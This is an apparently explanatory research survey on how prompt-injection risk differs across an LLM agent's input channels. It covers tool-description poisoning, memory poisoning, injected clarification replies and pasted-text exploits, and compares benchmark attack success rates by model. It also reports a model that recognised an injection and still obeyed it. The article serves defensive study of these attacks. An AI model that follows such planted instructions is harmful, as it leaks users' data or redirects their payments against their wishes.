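# Attributing risk to individual input channels in multi-source LLM applications

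## The inputs of an LLM application and who can write to them

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM application is a program that collects text for the model to read and passes the model's output to a user or to other software, often many times in one job. The application is an agent if the model carries out a task by calling software functions, known as tools, and reading their results over several steps. Coding assistants and email assistants are familiar examples.

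The developer writes some of the text that the model in an LLM application reads, and the user types some of it. The rest comes from documents, websites, inboxes and other companies' software. A channel (many researchers say "surface") is a route by which text enters the model's context, which is everything the model can read at a given moment. A full-featured agent has six channels: the system prompt, tool descriptions, user messages, retrieved documents, tool outputs and memory. Someone who wants to misuse the agent may need to write to only one of them. Attributing risk to channels means working out how much each one adds to the danger, so that whoever runs the application knows which ones are worth protecting.

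### One request to an email assistant

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) opens with the example of an assistant that can read, send and forward email. Suppose a user asks such an assistant to check whether the latest message from a colleague, Dana, fits the firm's travel policy, and to reply to her.

The system prompt holds the developer's general instructions, safety guidelines and constraints, and is in place before the user types anything. According to Wallace and colleagues, only the developer can supply it, so an outsider can't ordinarily write to it. However, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) counts system prompts among the routes by which hostile instructions can reach an agent. This could happen if a developer copied part of the prompt from a public template written by a stranger.

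The model also receives tool descriptions from the start. These explain what each tool does and how to call it, and Anthropic's *Define tools*, part of the Claude documentation, recommends at least three or four sentences per tool. Because the model receives the descriptions before it chooses a tool, even a tool it never calls can add text to its input. Often the application's developer did not write that text. Many applications connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Its specification requires applications to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional labels describing its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the maintainers call every such label a hint that is not guaranteed to describe the tool faithfully. The free-text description comes from the same server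 as the labels, and an outsider who runs that server can write anything in it. Anthropic's interface then combines the tool definitions and the developer's own prompt into a single system prompt, so an outsider's text can end up in the same block as the developer's rules.

The next input is the user message. The user who writes it may be the attacker, for instance someone trying to get around the developer's restrictions. An honest user can also deliver an attack by accident. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes an exploit in which a website secretly adds instructions to text that a visitor copies and then pastes into a chatbot.

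To find the travel policy, the assistant searches the firm's files and adds the best-matching passages, called retrieved documents, to the context. Colleagues normally write these documents, but if the search covers the public web, anyone can. Greshake and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant text on a website or in a social media post and then use search engine optimisation to raise its ranking in the results. Some applications run the search as a tool, which makes retrieved documents a type of tool output.

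The assistant now calls its reading function, which returns Dana's email as text. This text is a tool output, the channel most open to strangers in an email assistant, since anyone who knows the address can write to it. The model drafts a reply, calls the sending function and receives a confirmation, which is another tool output.

Memory comes in at both ends of the job. In the test environment of Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), *MemoryDojo*, each session starts with an empty context, and the software puts notes from earlier sessions in front of the user's new request. After the session, the memory system receives a record of what happened, tool outputs included, and decides what to keep. The agent writes its own memory, which makes the channel look safe. But it writes from material that outsiders supplied. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*,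 found four occasions on which agents save something for later:

- some text in the context tells the agent to remember it;
- a standing rule in the system prompt tells the agent to store whatever seems relevant;
- the context fills up or the session ends, and the agent condenses the history;
- the agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure.

An attacker can exploit all four just by sending an email or publishing a web page. Yang and colleagues describe an email that disguises an instruction to forward invoices to a certain address as the user's own preference. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory may store the preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the context. Greshake and colleagues had already demonstrated a simple version in 2023, with a chat application that saved part of an attack in its notes and was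 compromised again when a user asked it to read them in a new session.

### One sequence of tokens

Before the model processes the inputs, software joins them into one long sequence and cuts it into tokens, the word fragments on which a language model operates. Wallace and colleagues describe special tokens that chat models use to mark where a system message, a user message or a tool output begins. A model learns in training what usually follows these markers, but no separate mechanism stops it from acting on an instruction that appears in the wrong place.

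In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for, say, a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by passing the input separately from the query, so that the database engine never interprets it as a command. A language model offers no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C concludes that developers may only ever be able to make prompt injection rarer and less harmful, not rule it out.

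Dash and colleagues describe two parts of this weakness. A model cannot reliably separate instructions from data, and it cannot reliably identify which source a passage came from when several sources share a context. The second failing matters more for comparing channels, because a model that cannot identify a sentence's source cannot apply a rule about which sources to trust. Channels can still differ, because position, formatting and training all affect how likely a model is to treat a sentence as an instruction, though one has to test to find the size of the effect.

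### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input so that it acts against the wishes of its user or deployer. According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), the independent researcher Simon Willison proposed the name in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases. At the time, people mostly pictured an attacker typing instructions directly to the model.

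Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read during somebody else's task. They tried it on chat applications they had built on OpenAI's models, on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on the code-completion product GitHub Copilot. The planted instructions could steer the models, and in most cases the effect lasted for the rest of the session. Requests that Bing Chat typically blocked when a user typed them were not blocked when the model read them on a web page. This was an early sign that the same text can be treated differently depending on the channel it comes through. These were demonstrations on products that have since changed, and they don't show how often such attacks work.

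Wallace and colleagues classify injections by who supplies the text. An injection is direct when the end user puts it into the input, and indirect when it sits in a third party's material, such as a search result. A pasted snippet containing an injection fits this scheme poorly. It counts as direct because it arrives in the user's message, although the user is the victim and doesn't know the instruction is there. The application can identify the channel through which a sentence arrived, but not who wrote it.

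### The instruction hierarchy

In April 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training LLMs to rank instructions by their source. They compared existing LLMs to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. In their ranking, system messages outrank user messages, which outrank text from third parties. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it agrees with the higher-ranked ones, so a car-sales bot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks. If the instruction conflicts with them, the model should ignore it, or refuse when there is no other way to proceed.

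They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to do this using generated examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" across different ranks and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. For simplicity, they treated every instruction in web pages and tool results as conflicting.

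The trained model resisted attacks better on all the main tests, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack that Wallace and colleagues had deliberately left out of training, including injections through tools other than the browser, which suggests it had learned something about rank in general. The training also caused some extra refusals of harmless requests, mainly on two tests designed to provoke them. Wallace and colleagues expected that strong attacks would still succeed.

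*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this as the first training-based response to prompt injection. It reports that no recipe published since then had used more than three or four levels, and it proposes five.

The hierarchy's three ranks do not fit the six input channels well. Tool descriptions have no rank of their own, and interfaces like Anthropic's put them in the system prompt, which has the highest rank. Memory is a bigger problem because it can raise the rank of text. In the set-up that Yang and colleagues use, a sentence that arrived as tool output, the lowest rank, can return in the next session attached to the user's request. So even a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would give some outsiders' text more authority than anyone intended. Whether models do follow it is an empirical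 question.

### Four questions in one

The risk of an input channel depends on four things: whether an attacker can write to it, whether the attacker's content reaches the model, whether the model follows the instructions in that content, and what harm can result.

Anyone can send the email assistant a message, but the assistant may never open it. Hardly anyone can edit its tool descriptions, but the model reads them on every request. The possible harm depends on what the system can do. David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides an instruction for the model to approve the application. If the system only scores CVs, the damage is one undeserved interview. If the same model also has tools, an attacker could at worst do anything that direct access to those tools would allow.

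The first three questions multiply. The chance that an attack succeeds is the chance that the attacker gets text into the channel, times the chance that the model then reads it, times the chance that the model obeys what it has read. Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose a model obeys 60% of the instructions it finds in tool descriptions and only 5% of those it finds in emails. Suppose also that attackers have reached the tool descriptions of one deployment in a thousand, whereas every deployment gets hostile mail and opens half of it. The chance of a successful attack is then

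- through tool descriptions: 0.001 × 1 × 0.60 = 0.06%
- through email: 1 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5%

The calculated risk from email is about forty times that from tool descriptions, although the model is twelve times as likely to follow instructions in tool descriptions. A deployer who considered only that likelihood would mistakenly defend tool descriptions before email.

Most published studies measure only whether the model follows a hostile instruction. The experimenters plant the instruction themselves and arrange for the model to read it. Sakib and colleagues add that the resulting score generally holds only for the channel the benchmark used, though readers tend to treat it as a property of the model. Yang and colleagues are an exception, since they count separately how often a planted instruction gets into memory, how often the agent retrieves it, and how often later behaviour changes.

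### Attack success rate, utility and an AgentDojo episode

The standard measure of obedience is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Over N runs,

ASR = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

where y is 1 for a run in which the attacker succeeds and 0 otherwise. Sakib and colleagues compute it separately for each model, each group of tasks and each channel. If the model fails to read the planted text in some runs, the plain rate mixes reading with obeying. A conditional attack success rate avoids this by counting only the runs in which the model did read it.

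Along with the attack success rate, researchers report utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. They need both measures because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no legitimate tasks.

Several later experiments on channels take both measures from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for agents that handle untrusted data. It simulates an office workspace, Slack messaging, travel booking and online banking.

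The AgentDojo environment contains an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, all filled with made-up data, and 24 tools that read or change them. In the user task, the user asks how many appointments there are on a certain day and what they are about. The attacker wants a security code from the user's inbox sent to an outside address. Some spots in the data, such as the text of a calendar entry, are placeholders where an outsider could plausibly have written something. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls needed to solve it, and AgentDojo uses that list to put the attack text in placeholders that those calls will return.

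Then the agent runs. It receives the question, queries the calendar and gets back the day's entries, including the planted text. It may answer the question, or it may look for the code. When it has finished, one function checks whether it answered correctly, and another checks whether it sent out the code. Both are ordinary program code that inspects the output and the state of the environment. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because a text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

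Pairing each user task with each attacker goal in the same environment (40 × 6 in the workspace) gave 629 test cases across the four environments. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that there are now more than 900. A full run produces three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks solved with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent solves the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share in which the attacker achieves their goal. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, scored 69%, 50% and 48% respectively.

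Those scores are out of date, but the 2024 results also show how an attack success rate can mislead. Cohere's Command R+ had the lowest rate, about 1%, but it solved only a quarter of the user tasks even without an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often fail to finish the attacker's task even when the injection has worked, so a low rate can reflect a lack of ability. Four phrasings of the attack, placed in the same positions and tested against the same GPT-4o, had success rates ranging from 4% to 58%. In the Slack environment the rate reached 92%, perhaps because attackers there controlled a large part of what the tools returned. A difference between two channels is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenters held the model, the wording and the tasks fixed.

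AgentDojo's design also fixes the answers to three of the four questions. It assumes that the attacker can write to the placeholders, puts them where the task will lead the agent to read, and limits the possible harm to a list of attacker goals. Only whether the agent obeys the injected text can vary, and the original version tests this only for text in tool outputs. Later researchers have changed one part of the design at a time. Yang and colleagues combined AgentDojo's tasks into long series of sessions that share a memory, while Sakib and colleagues kept the tasks and moved the attack text from a tool's output to its description.

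## Experiments that move the same instruction between tool outputs and tool descriptions

An attacker who controls an outside tool can put an instruction in the tool's description or in its output, both of which the model may read. According to Sakib and colleagues, the standard benchmarks almost always put the instruction in the output.

The model reads every tool's description, whether or not it uses the tool. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a poisoned description can therefore hijack an agent that never calls the poisoned tool. The instruction can direct the agent to misuse another, benign tool.

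### Early evidence on tool descriptions

The security company Invariant Labs described this attack in April 2025 and called it tool poisoning. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) then built the first benchmark for it, *MCPTox*, from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools in total. In each of 1,348 test cases, they added one invented tool with a poisoned description to a server's genuine tools, gave the model an innocent request and recorded which tools it tried to call. They counted the attack as successful if the model used a genuine tool to do what the attacker wanted.

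Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. The most effective attacks, which succeeded 46.7% of the time, kept the user's request but changed one detail, such as the recipient of an email. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in under 3% of cases. All these models are now old, but the results showed that attackers can use tool descriptions as a channel.

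Wang and colleagues took a step towards establishing whether tool descriptions are more or less dangerous than tool outputs. They took attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides instructions in tool outputs, and placed them in descriptions. Qwen3-8b followed 0.1% of them with reasoning on and none with reasoning off. On the same model, texts written specially for descriptions had succeeded 41.8% of the time with reasoning on and 14.0% with it off. Wang and colleagues suggest that an instruction in a tool's output gets attention because it is the latest thing the model has read, while the same instruction in a description is one entry in a long list and doesn't specify when to act. The texts they wrote for descriptions always included a condition for acting and a plausible reason.

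The experiment compares two sets of texts within one channel, so it doesn't show that descriptions are the weaker channel. Comparing the channels would require the success rate of the InjecAgent texts in tool outputs on the same model, and results from more than one small model.

### The same bytes in two places

Sakib and colleagues published such a comparison in May 2026. They paired user tasks with attacker tasks from AgentDojo's four suites (banking, Slack, travel and workspace) and ran every pair twice, once with the attack text appended to the output of an attacker-controlled tool and once with byte-identical text appended to that tool's description. The text presented the attacker's goal as a required step before the user's task, and only the goal changed between attacker tasks.

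They did this with 13 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek, making 3,415 attempts through each of the two channels. They set the temperature to zero so that each model chose its most likely next token and chance had little effect on the results. They used the same code to judge success in both conditions.

AgentDojo's original tests showed that rewording an attack can greatly change its success rate, so a fair comparison of channels has to keep the wording fixed. A paired design uses the same text, goal and task in both channels, so none of these can explain why a model follows the text in one channel and ignores it in the other.

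The remaining difference reflects location and everything that changes with it. A description comes earlier in the sequence than an output and under a different label, and the model rereads it at each step. The chance that the model reads the instruction also differs. Sakib and colleagues report the plain attack success rate, not the conditional one, so their figure includes attempts in which the agent never called the tool and therefore never saw the text in its output. Still, other models given the same tasks followed instructions in tool outputs about half the time, so unread text is unlikely to explain the very low rates of a few models.

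In the Slack suite, GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's goal in 24 of 25 attempts when the instruction was in a tool's output and in 1 of 25 when it was in the tool's description. Gemini-3-Flash did so in 21 of 105 attempts through outputs and 103 of 105 through descriptions.

### Worst-channel risk, underestimation and ranking inversion

Sakib and colleagues define ASR(m, s, c) as the attack success rate of a model m in a suite s through a channel c, and derive three further measures from it. Averaged over the four suites, the rate for GPT-4.1 is 54.9% through tool outputs and 6.8% through tool descriptions. For Gemini-3-Flash, it is 8.8% through outputs and 74.6% through descriptions.

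Worst-channel risk is the higher of the two rates:

Worst(m, s) = max[ASR(m, s, output), ASR(m, s, description)]

Worst-channel risk is the risk from an attacker who knows which channel works better on the target model and uses it. For GPT-4.1, that channel is the tool output in every suite, and the average worst-channel risk is 54.9%. For Gemini-3-Flash, it is always the tool description, and the average is 74.6%.

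Underestimation error is how much risk an evaluator misses by testing only tool outputs:

Error(m) = average over suites of [Worst(m, s) − ASR(m, s, output)]

For GPT-4.1 the error is 54.9 − 54.9 = 0. For Gemini-3-Flash it is 74.6 − 8.8 = 65.8 percentage points, the largest in the study. The maximum applies within each suite, before averaging. GPT-4o therefore has an error of 1.4 points rather than zero, because it is more vulnerable through outputs in three suites but slightly more vulnerable through descriptions in the travel suite.

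The following averages, in per cent, come from the per-suite rates that Sakib and colleagues published. The last column is in percentage points.

| Model | Tool outputs | Tool descriptions | Worst-channel risk | Underestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 61.6 | 53.6 | 61.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9 | 6.8 | 54.9 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 27.2 | 54.7 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4 | 44.6 | 51.2 | 5.8 |
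| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8 | 74.6 | 74.6 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 29.4 |

The mean error over all 13 models is 9.1 points, but the median is 1.4. Without Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, the mean falls to 2.1 points. Even that may be slightly too high, because the larger of two noisy rates tends to exceed the true maximum. For instance, part of Ministral-3B's error comes from the Slack suite, where the attack succeeded 3 times in 25 through descriptions and 2 times in 25 through outputs. Testing outputs alone therefore gave about the right level of risk for most of these models, but was badly wrong for Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4.

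A company that accepted only models scoring below 10% on tool outputs would have approved GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, which looked safest on that test, and rejected the other eleven. Yet both exceed 10% on tool descriptions, and Gemini-3-Flash has the highest description rate of all thirteen models.

The last measure, ranking inversion, concerns comparisons between models. Writing A(i, c) for model i's average rate on channel c, two models i and j swap order if

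[A(i, output) − A(j, output)] × [A(i, description) − A(j, description)] < 0

GPT-4.1 is more vulnerable than Gemini-3-Flash to instructions in tool outputs (54.9 vs. 8.8) but less vulnerable to instructions in tool descriptions (6.8 vs. 74.6). Of the 78 pairs among the thirteen models, 35 (44.9%), including this one, swap order between the two channels. If the channel did not affect the ranking, no pairs would swap.

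The two outliers affect the share of swaps less than they affect the mean error. Without them, 19 of the remaining 55 pairs still swap, or about a third. However, the measure counts every swap equally, regardless of the size of the gaps. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o swap although they are only 1.6 points apart on outputs, a difference that a few more attempts could reverse. Sakib and colleagues give a 95% interval of 33.3% to 57.7% for the share of swaps. This is probably too narrow, because they resampled pairs of models as if the pairs were independent, although each model belongs to twelve pairs.

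### Why there is no single ranking of channels

Averaged over all models and suites, the attack succeeded 37.5% of the time through outputs and 31.5% through descriptions. These averages are a poor guide to which channel to defend first, because starting with outputs would be right for GPT-4.1 but a serious mistake for Gemini-3-Flash.

Sakib and colleagues test for this by fitting two logistic regressions to the 6,830 attempts. A logistic regression predicts the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The simpler regression is

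log odds = model + channel + suite + attacker's task

Here the channel has one coefficient, so moving the text from the output to the description must multiply the odds by the same factor for every model. This fits the average rates badly, since the move divides the odds by about 17 for GPT-4.1 and multiplies them by about 30 for Gemini-3-Flash.

The fuller regression adds an interaction between model and channel, so that each model has its own channel effect. With 13 models and two channels, this takes (13 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 12 extra parameters. The likelihood ratio statistic measures how much better the fuller version fits:

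LR = 2 × (log likelihood of the fuller version − log likelihood of the simpler one)

Extra parameters always improve the fit a little. If the channel had the same effect on every model, LR would average about 12, the number of extra parameters (or "degrees of freedom"), and would exceed 21 only one time in twenty. Sakib and colleagues obtained 1036.4. Their appendix gives 1351.5 with 26 degrees of freedom for what they describe as the same comparison, and they do not explain the difference. The test also treats the attempts as independent, although the same tasks recur for every model and in both channels, so the probability they report (about 10⁻²¹⁴) shouldn't be taken literally. Neither problem is nearly large enough to make a common effect plausible.

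Neither tool outputs nor tool descriptions are the more vulnerable channel in every case. Of the 52 combinations of model and suite, 22 are more vulnerable through outputs by over 10 points, 11 are more vulnerable through descriptions by over 10 points, and the other 19 lie within 10 points either way. An interaction alone wouldn't rule out a universal ranking, because the test would also detect one if descriptions were worse for every model, but by a lot for some and a little for others.

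The attacker's task matters even more than the channel. The channel alone explains 0.0% of the variation in outcomes, the combination of model and channel explains 16.7%, and the combination of model and attacker's task explains 34.4%. The last figure is higher partly because there are many more combinations of models with tasks than of models with the two channels, and dividing results into more groups always explains some extra variation. Sakib and colleagues treat the breakdown as descriptive only. Even so, a deployer who tests both channels with a single attacker task could easily get a misleading answer.

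### Predicting the riskier channel

If each model has its own weak channel, a deployer would want to know whether the channel that is weak on one kind of work is also weak on another. Sakib and colleagues held out one suite at a time. For each model, they found which channel had the higher average rate on the other three suites and predicted that the same channel would be riskier on the held-out suite.

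The method correctly predicted the better channel in 40 of 52 cases (76.9%). Always guessing "outputs" is a fairer baseline than chance, and it would have been right in 31 cases, with three more tied. The method improves on that baseline, but by less than it improves on chance. An attacker who followed its predictions would have succeeded 44.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for one who always used outputs and 46.5% for one who always knew the better channel.

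That is a gain of 6.6 points over always using outputs, but its 95% interval includes zero, running from −1.5 to 18.2. To calculate the interval, Sakib and colleagues rightly resampled whole models instead of single results, because the four results from one model are not independent. With only 13 models, the interval is bound to be wide. Correct and incorrect predictions also cluster by model. The predictions are right on all four suites for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, among others. They are wrong on all four for Qwen3-32B, which is more vulnerable through descriptions in banking and workspace and through outputs in Slack and travel.

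Knowing a model's developer does not help predict its weaker channel if no other model from that developer has been tested. When Sakib and colleagues predicted a model's weaker channel using only other developers' models, their hypothetical attacker did worse (30.5%) than one who always used tool outputs. The weaker channel can also differ between models from the same developer, as it does for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. Testing the model directly is much more informative. Running five task pairs through both channels, then attacking whichever looked weaker, captured 73% of the possible gain over always using outputs.

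### How much depends on the set-up and the wording

Sakib and colleagues repeated the experiment on a small scale outside AgentDojo. They wrote four simple scenarios, such as a payment that the attacker tries to redirect, and ran four of the models five times on each scenario and channel, for 160 runs. Gemini-3-Flash followed every instruction in a tool description and none in a tool output. GPT-4.1 again followed instructions in outputs more often, at 100% compared with 50% in descriptions. Qwen3-32B followed 65% in both.

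In AgentDojo, Llama-3.3-70B was more vulnerable through tool outputs in all four suites, averaging 32% against 5% for tool descriptions. The small replication reversed this, with 25% for outputs and 75% for descriptions. Each replication rate comes from only 20 runs, and the five repetitions of a scenario tend to give the same result at temperature zero, so each rate rests on little more than four separate observations. The reversal might be an accident of the four scenarios, or it might mean that a model's weaker channel depends on the software around it. The replication supports the claim that models differ, but it gives weaker support to the idea that each model is consistently more vulnerable through one channel.

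Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, give some evidence for the second possibility. They tested 18 models in 12 agent frameworks, the ready-made software that connects a model to its tools, using 45 attack scenarios, most of them in tool descriptions. In nine of the frameworks, the overall attack success rate was almost the same, between 23.4% and 26.1%, but the rate for one model, Llama 4 Maverick, varied by 36.5 percentage points across those nine. The highest overall rate, 34.4%, was in smolagents, which presents tools to the model as pieces of program code with comments. Shaikh and Montaruli think that safety training based on ordinary tool definitions doesn't carry over to this format.

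The larger gap in the evidence concerns wording, because the main experiment uses only one template. That template includes a condition for acting and a reason, both of which Wang and colleagues consider necessary in a description. Text better suited to outputs might have produced a different set of preferences. Sakib and colleagues partly address this by varying the template on models that are especially vulnerable through descriptions. The full template succeeded 42.2% of the time on these models. Removing the condition raised the rate to 51.7%, removing the reason raised it to 46.7%, and the bare instruction still worked 21.7% of the time.

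These results count against Wang and colleagues' explanation, at least for these models, because descriptions worked without a condition or a reason. Sakib and colleagues also attribute earlier reports that description attacks hardly work to the narrow choice of models. This is plausible because the InjecAgent comparison used a single small Qwen model, but it is unproven because the texts also differed. Settling the question would take several independently written texts, each tested in both channels on the same models, whereas Sakib and colleagues tried the shortened templates only in descriptions.

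The experiment also doesn't include an adaptive attacker, who would revise the text after seeing the model's response. Worst-channel risk reflects only the more effective of two placements for one fixed text. An attacker who improved the text could do better in either channel, and the gain might be larger in the one that now looks safe. The study leaves out user messages, system prompts, retrieved documents and memory, so the worse of these two channels may not be a model's worst overall. Sakib and colleagues tested a few defences, and some that reduced attacks through tool outputs left tool descriptions exposed.

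Other experiments have also found that the effect of an instruction's location depends on the model. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) reports this for different parts of an agent's working environment. Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, summarises a study of almost 1.9 million responses to conflicting instructions, in which the effect of an instruction's position reversed between model families. Han's own experiment, which moved a safety warning rather than an attack, had a more uniform result. The warning told the agent to inspect a tool's code before calling it, and it reduced harmful calls whether it was in the system prompt, the tool description or the user message.

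### Why models might differ

The proposed explanations are mostly conjecture. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that models learn to trust system and user text more than tool output, partly through deliberate training and partly because system instructions are nearly always followed in the conversations they learn from. Some interfaces place tool descriptions in the system prompt, so a model that had learned this well would ignore instructions in tool outputs but could still follow those in descriptions. GPT-5.4's behavior is consistent with this explanation, since it obeyed no instructions in 403 attempts through tool outputs.

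GPT-4.1 needs a different explanation. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) finds that some models reverse the intended ranking, and speculates that training data is partly responsible. In most recorded tool use, the tool is right. A search result or calculation is usually more reliable than the user's own belief, so a model could learn to defer to tools in general.

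*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) looked inside models for signs of which role they assign to text. Position influenced this more than the official role markers did, and early tokens resembled system text whatever their label. Tool descriptions come early, so this effect would give them some of the authority of system text. But it would push every model in the same direction, so it can't by itself explain the reversal between GPT-4.1 and Gemini-3-Flash. Differences in training seem the most likely cause, but outsiders can't check them because developers publish little about how they train models against injection.

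### Newer models

The 13 models in the paired experiment include none from Anthropic, and several were already old in May 2026. Shaikh and Montaruli tested a newer set of models in July 2026, and they ran the tool calls that the models proposed instead of only recording them. The overall attack success rate was 22.9%. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest rate at 0.4%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 1.5%, while GPT-5.5 had 12.4% and Amazon's Nova Pro had 49.7%. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only 10 runs, but in 4 of those it identified the text as a prompt injection and still carried out the instruction.

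Poisoned descriptions are therefore no longer a reliable attack on the most resistant models, but they still work about half the time on the least resistant. Newer models were not always safer, as the attack succeeded 43.7% of the time on Mistral Large 3 and 21.6% on Mistral Large 2.

Shaikh and Montaruli also break their results down by type of attack. Attacks in ordinary descriptions succeeded 27.2% of the time, and attacks in a tool's annotations 24.3%, with 26 of the 45 scenarios targeting the description field. These rates don't reliably rank the channels, because each type of attack has its own texts and so differs in wording as well as location, a problem that the paired design removes.

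## Experiments on user messages, clarification replies and system prompts

A model should never obey an attacker's instruction in a tool's output, so every successful attack through that channel is a model failure. But the model is supposed to obey user messages and system prompts. An agent should forward an invoice when its user asks, and it will usually also comply if an attacker makes the same request in the same channel. A high attack success rate in these channels therefore indicates danger only where an outsider can write to them.

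### The design of ASPI

*ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured attacks through user messages and through replies to the agent's clarifying questions, a channel that earlier benchmarks had mostly ignored. For example, an agent asked to book a hotel should ask for the city if the user hasn't given one. The reply then enters the model's context, including anything an attacker has added.

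ASPI, short for Ambiguous-State Prompt Injection, contains 728 scenarios built from AgentDojo's user tasks and attacker goals. In each one, Sehwag and colleagues deleted a single detail from the user's request. For example, a user who wanted the time of their next yoga class now asks only about their next class. The agent cannot find the missing detail with its tools, so it has to ask the user. They most often deleted dates, times and recipients.

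They ran ten models on every scenario under eight conditions. Four use the original, complete request:

- no attack;
- an attack in a tool's output;
- an attack added to the user's request;
- an attack in a second message from the user.

The other four use the shortened request and begin once the agent has asked its question:

- a harmless reply and no attack;
- an attack in the output of a tool used for the task;
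- an attack in the reply, which reaches the model as the output of a special tool for asking the user;
- an attack in the reply, which reaches the model as an ordinary user message.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the simulated user's replies. The four conditions that followed a question all continued from the same saved conversation, so differences between them can't come from anything that happened before the question. AgentDojo's own code checked whether the attack had succeeded.

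### User messages

When requests were complete, attacks in the user's message succeeded between 29.8% (Qwen3-32B) and 84.5% (Gemini-3-Flash) of the time, and more than half the time for seven of the ten models. GPT-5.4 carried out 66.3% of the attack instructions in user messages but none of those in tool outputs, as in the tests by Sakib and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out 75.7% of those in user messages and 2.1% of those in tool outputs.

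The wide gap between those two models' rates for user messages and tool outputs is what the instruction hierarchy is meant to produce, since a model should follow instructions from its user but not from a tool. The models look dangerous if one reads only the rate for user messages. DeepSeek V3.2 had almost no gap, with rates of 65.5% for user messages and 65.4% for tool outputs, so it gave a stranger's text about as much authority as its user's. The wording of the attack differed somewhat between the two channels, but this is unlikely to have cancelled out a real difference so exactly.

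The rate for user messages therefore matters to a deployer mainly when they contain text the user didn't type. Users paste text from websites, as in the exploit Greshake and colleagues described, and some applications insert an email or a document into the user's message. Such an application gives a stranger's text a higher rank than it would have had as a tool output. With GPT-5.4, that could give an attacker a good chance of success instead of almost none.

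### Clarification replies

Most models were much easier to attack through a reply than through a tool's output. The attack success rate rose from 1.8% to 34.0% for OpenAI's o3, from 2.2% to 35.7% for Gemini-3-Flash and from 11.1% to 63.1% for Kimi K2.5.

The first figure in each pair covers all 728 scenarios, but the second covers only those in which the model asked its question, which ranged from 54.0% of scenarios for Kimi K2.5 to 81.0% for GPT-5.4. Sehwag and colleagues also published paired comparisons, which use the same scenarios for both figures. For Kimi K2.5, these imply a starting rate of 16.8% instead of 11.1%, so the rise is 46.3 points rather than 52. For o3 and Gemini-3-Flash, the correction is about a point or less.

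The risk also depends on how often the agent asks for clarification, because an attacker can poison a reply only if the agent asks a question. Gemini-3-Flash asked in 74.9% of scenarios and obeyed 35.7% of the poisoned replies. An attacker who controlled every reply would therefore have succeeded in about 27% of these deliberately incomplete tasks. The share would be smaller in ordinary work, where requests are usually clearer.

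### Separating the moment from the channel

Two things change between an attack in a tool's output during normal work and an attack in a reply. The moment is different, because the agent has just asked a question, and so is the channel. ASPI has a condition that lies between the two, in which the agent has asked its question but the attack still arrives in the output of an ordinary tool. The total change therefore splits into two steps:

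total = (tool output after a question − tool output before) + (reply − tool output after a question)

For Gemini-3-Flash, the rates on matched scenarios were 2.4% for a tool output before any question, 7.4% for a tool output after one, and 35.7% for a reply. So

33.3 = (7.4 − 2.4) + (35.7 − 7.4) = 5.0 + 28.3

The moment accounts for 5.0 points (95% interval 2.9 to 7.2). Sehwag and colleagues attribute the remaining 28.3 points to the reply channel.

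The table gives the same calculation for all ten models, in percentage points. The last column shows how the success rate of attacks in user messages changed when those messages came after a question.

| Model | Moment | Remainder | Total | User message, after vs. before a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −20.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.2 | +4.7 | +4.9 | −7.4 |
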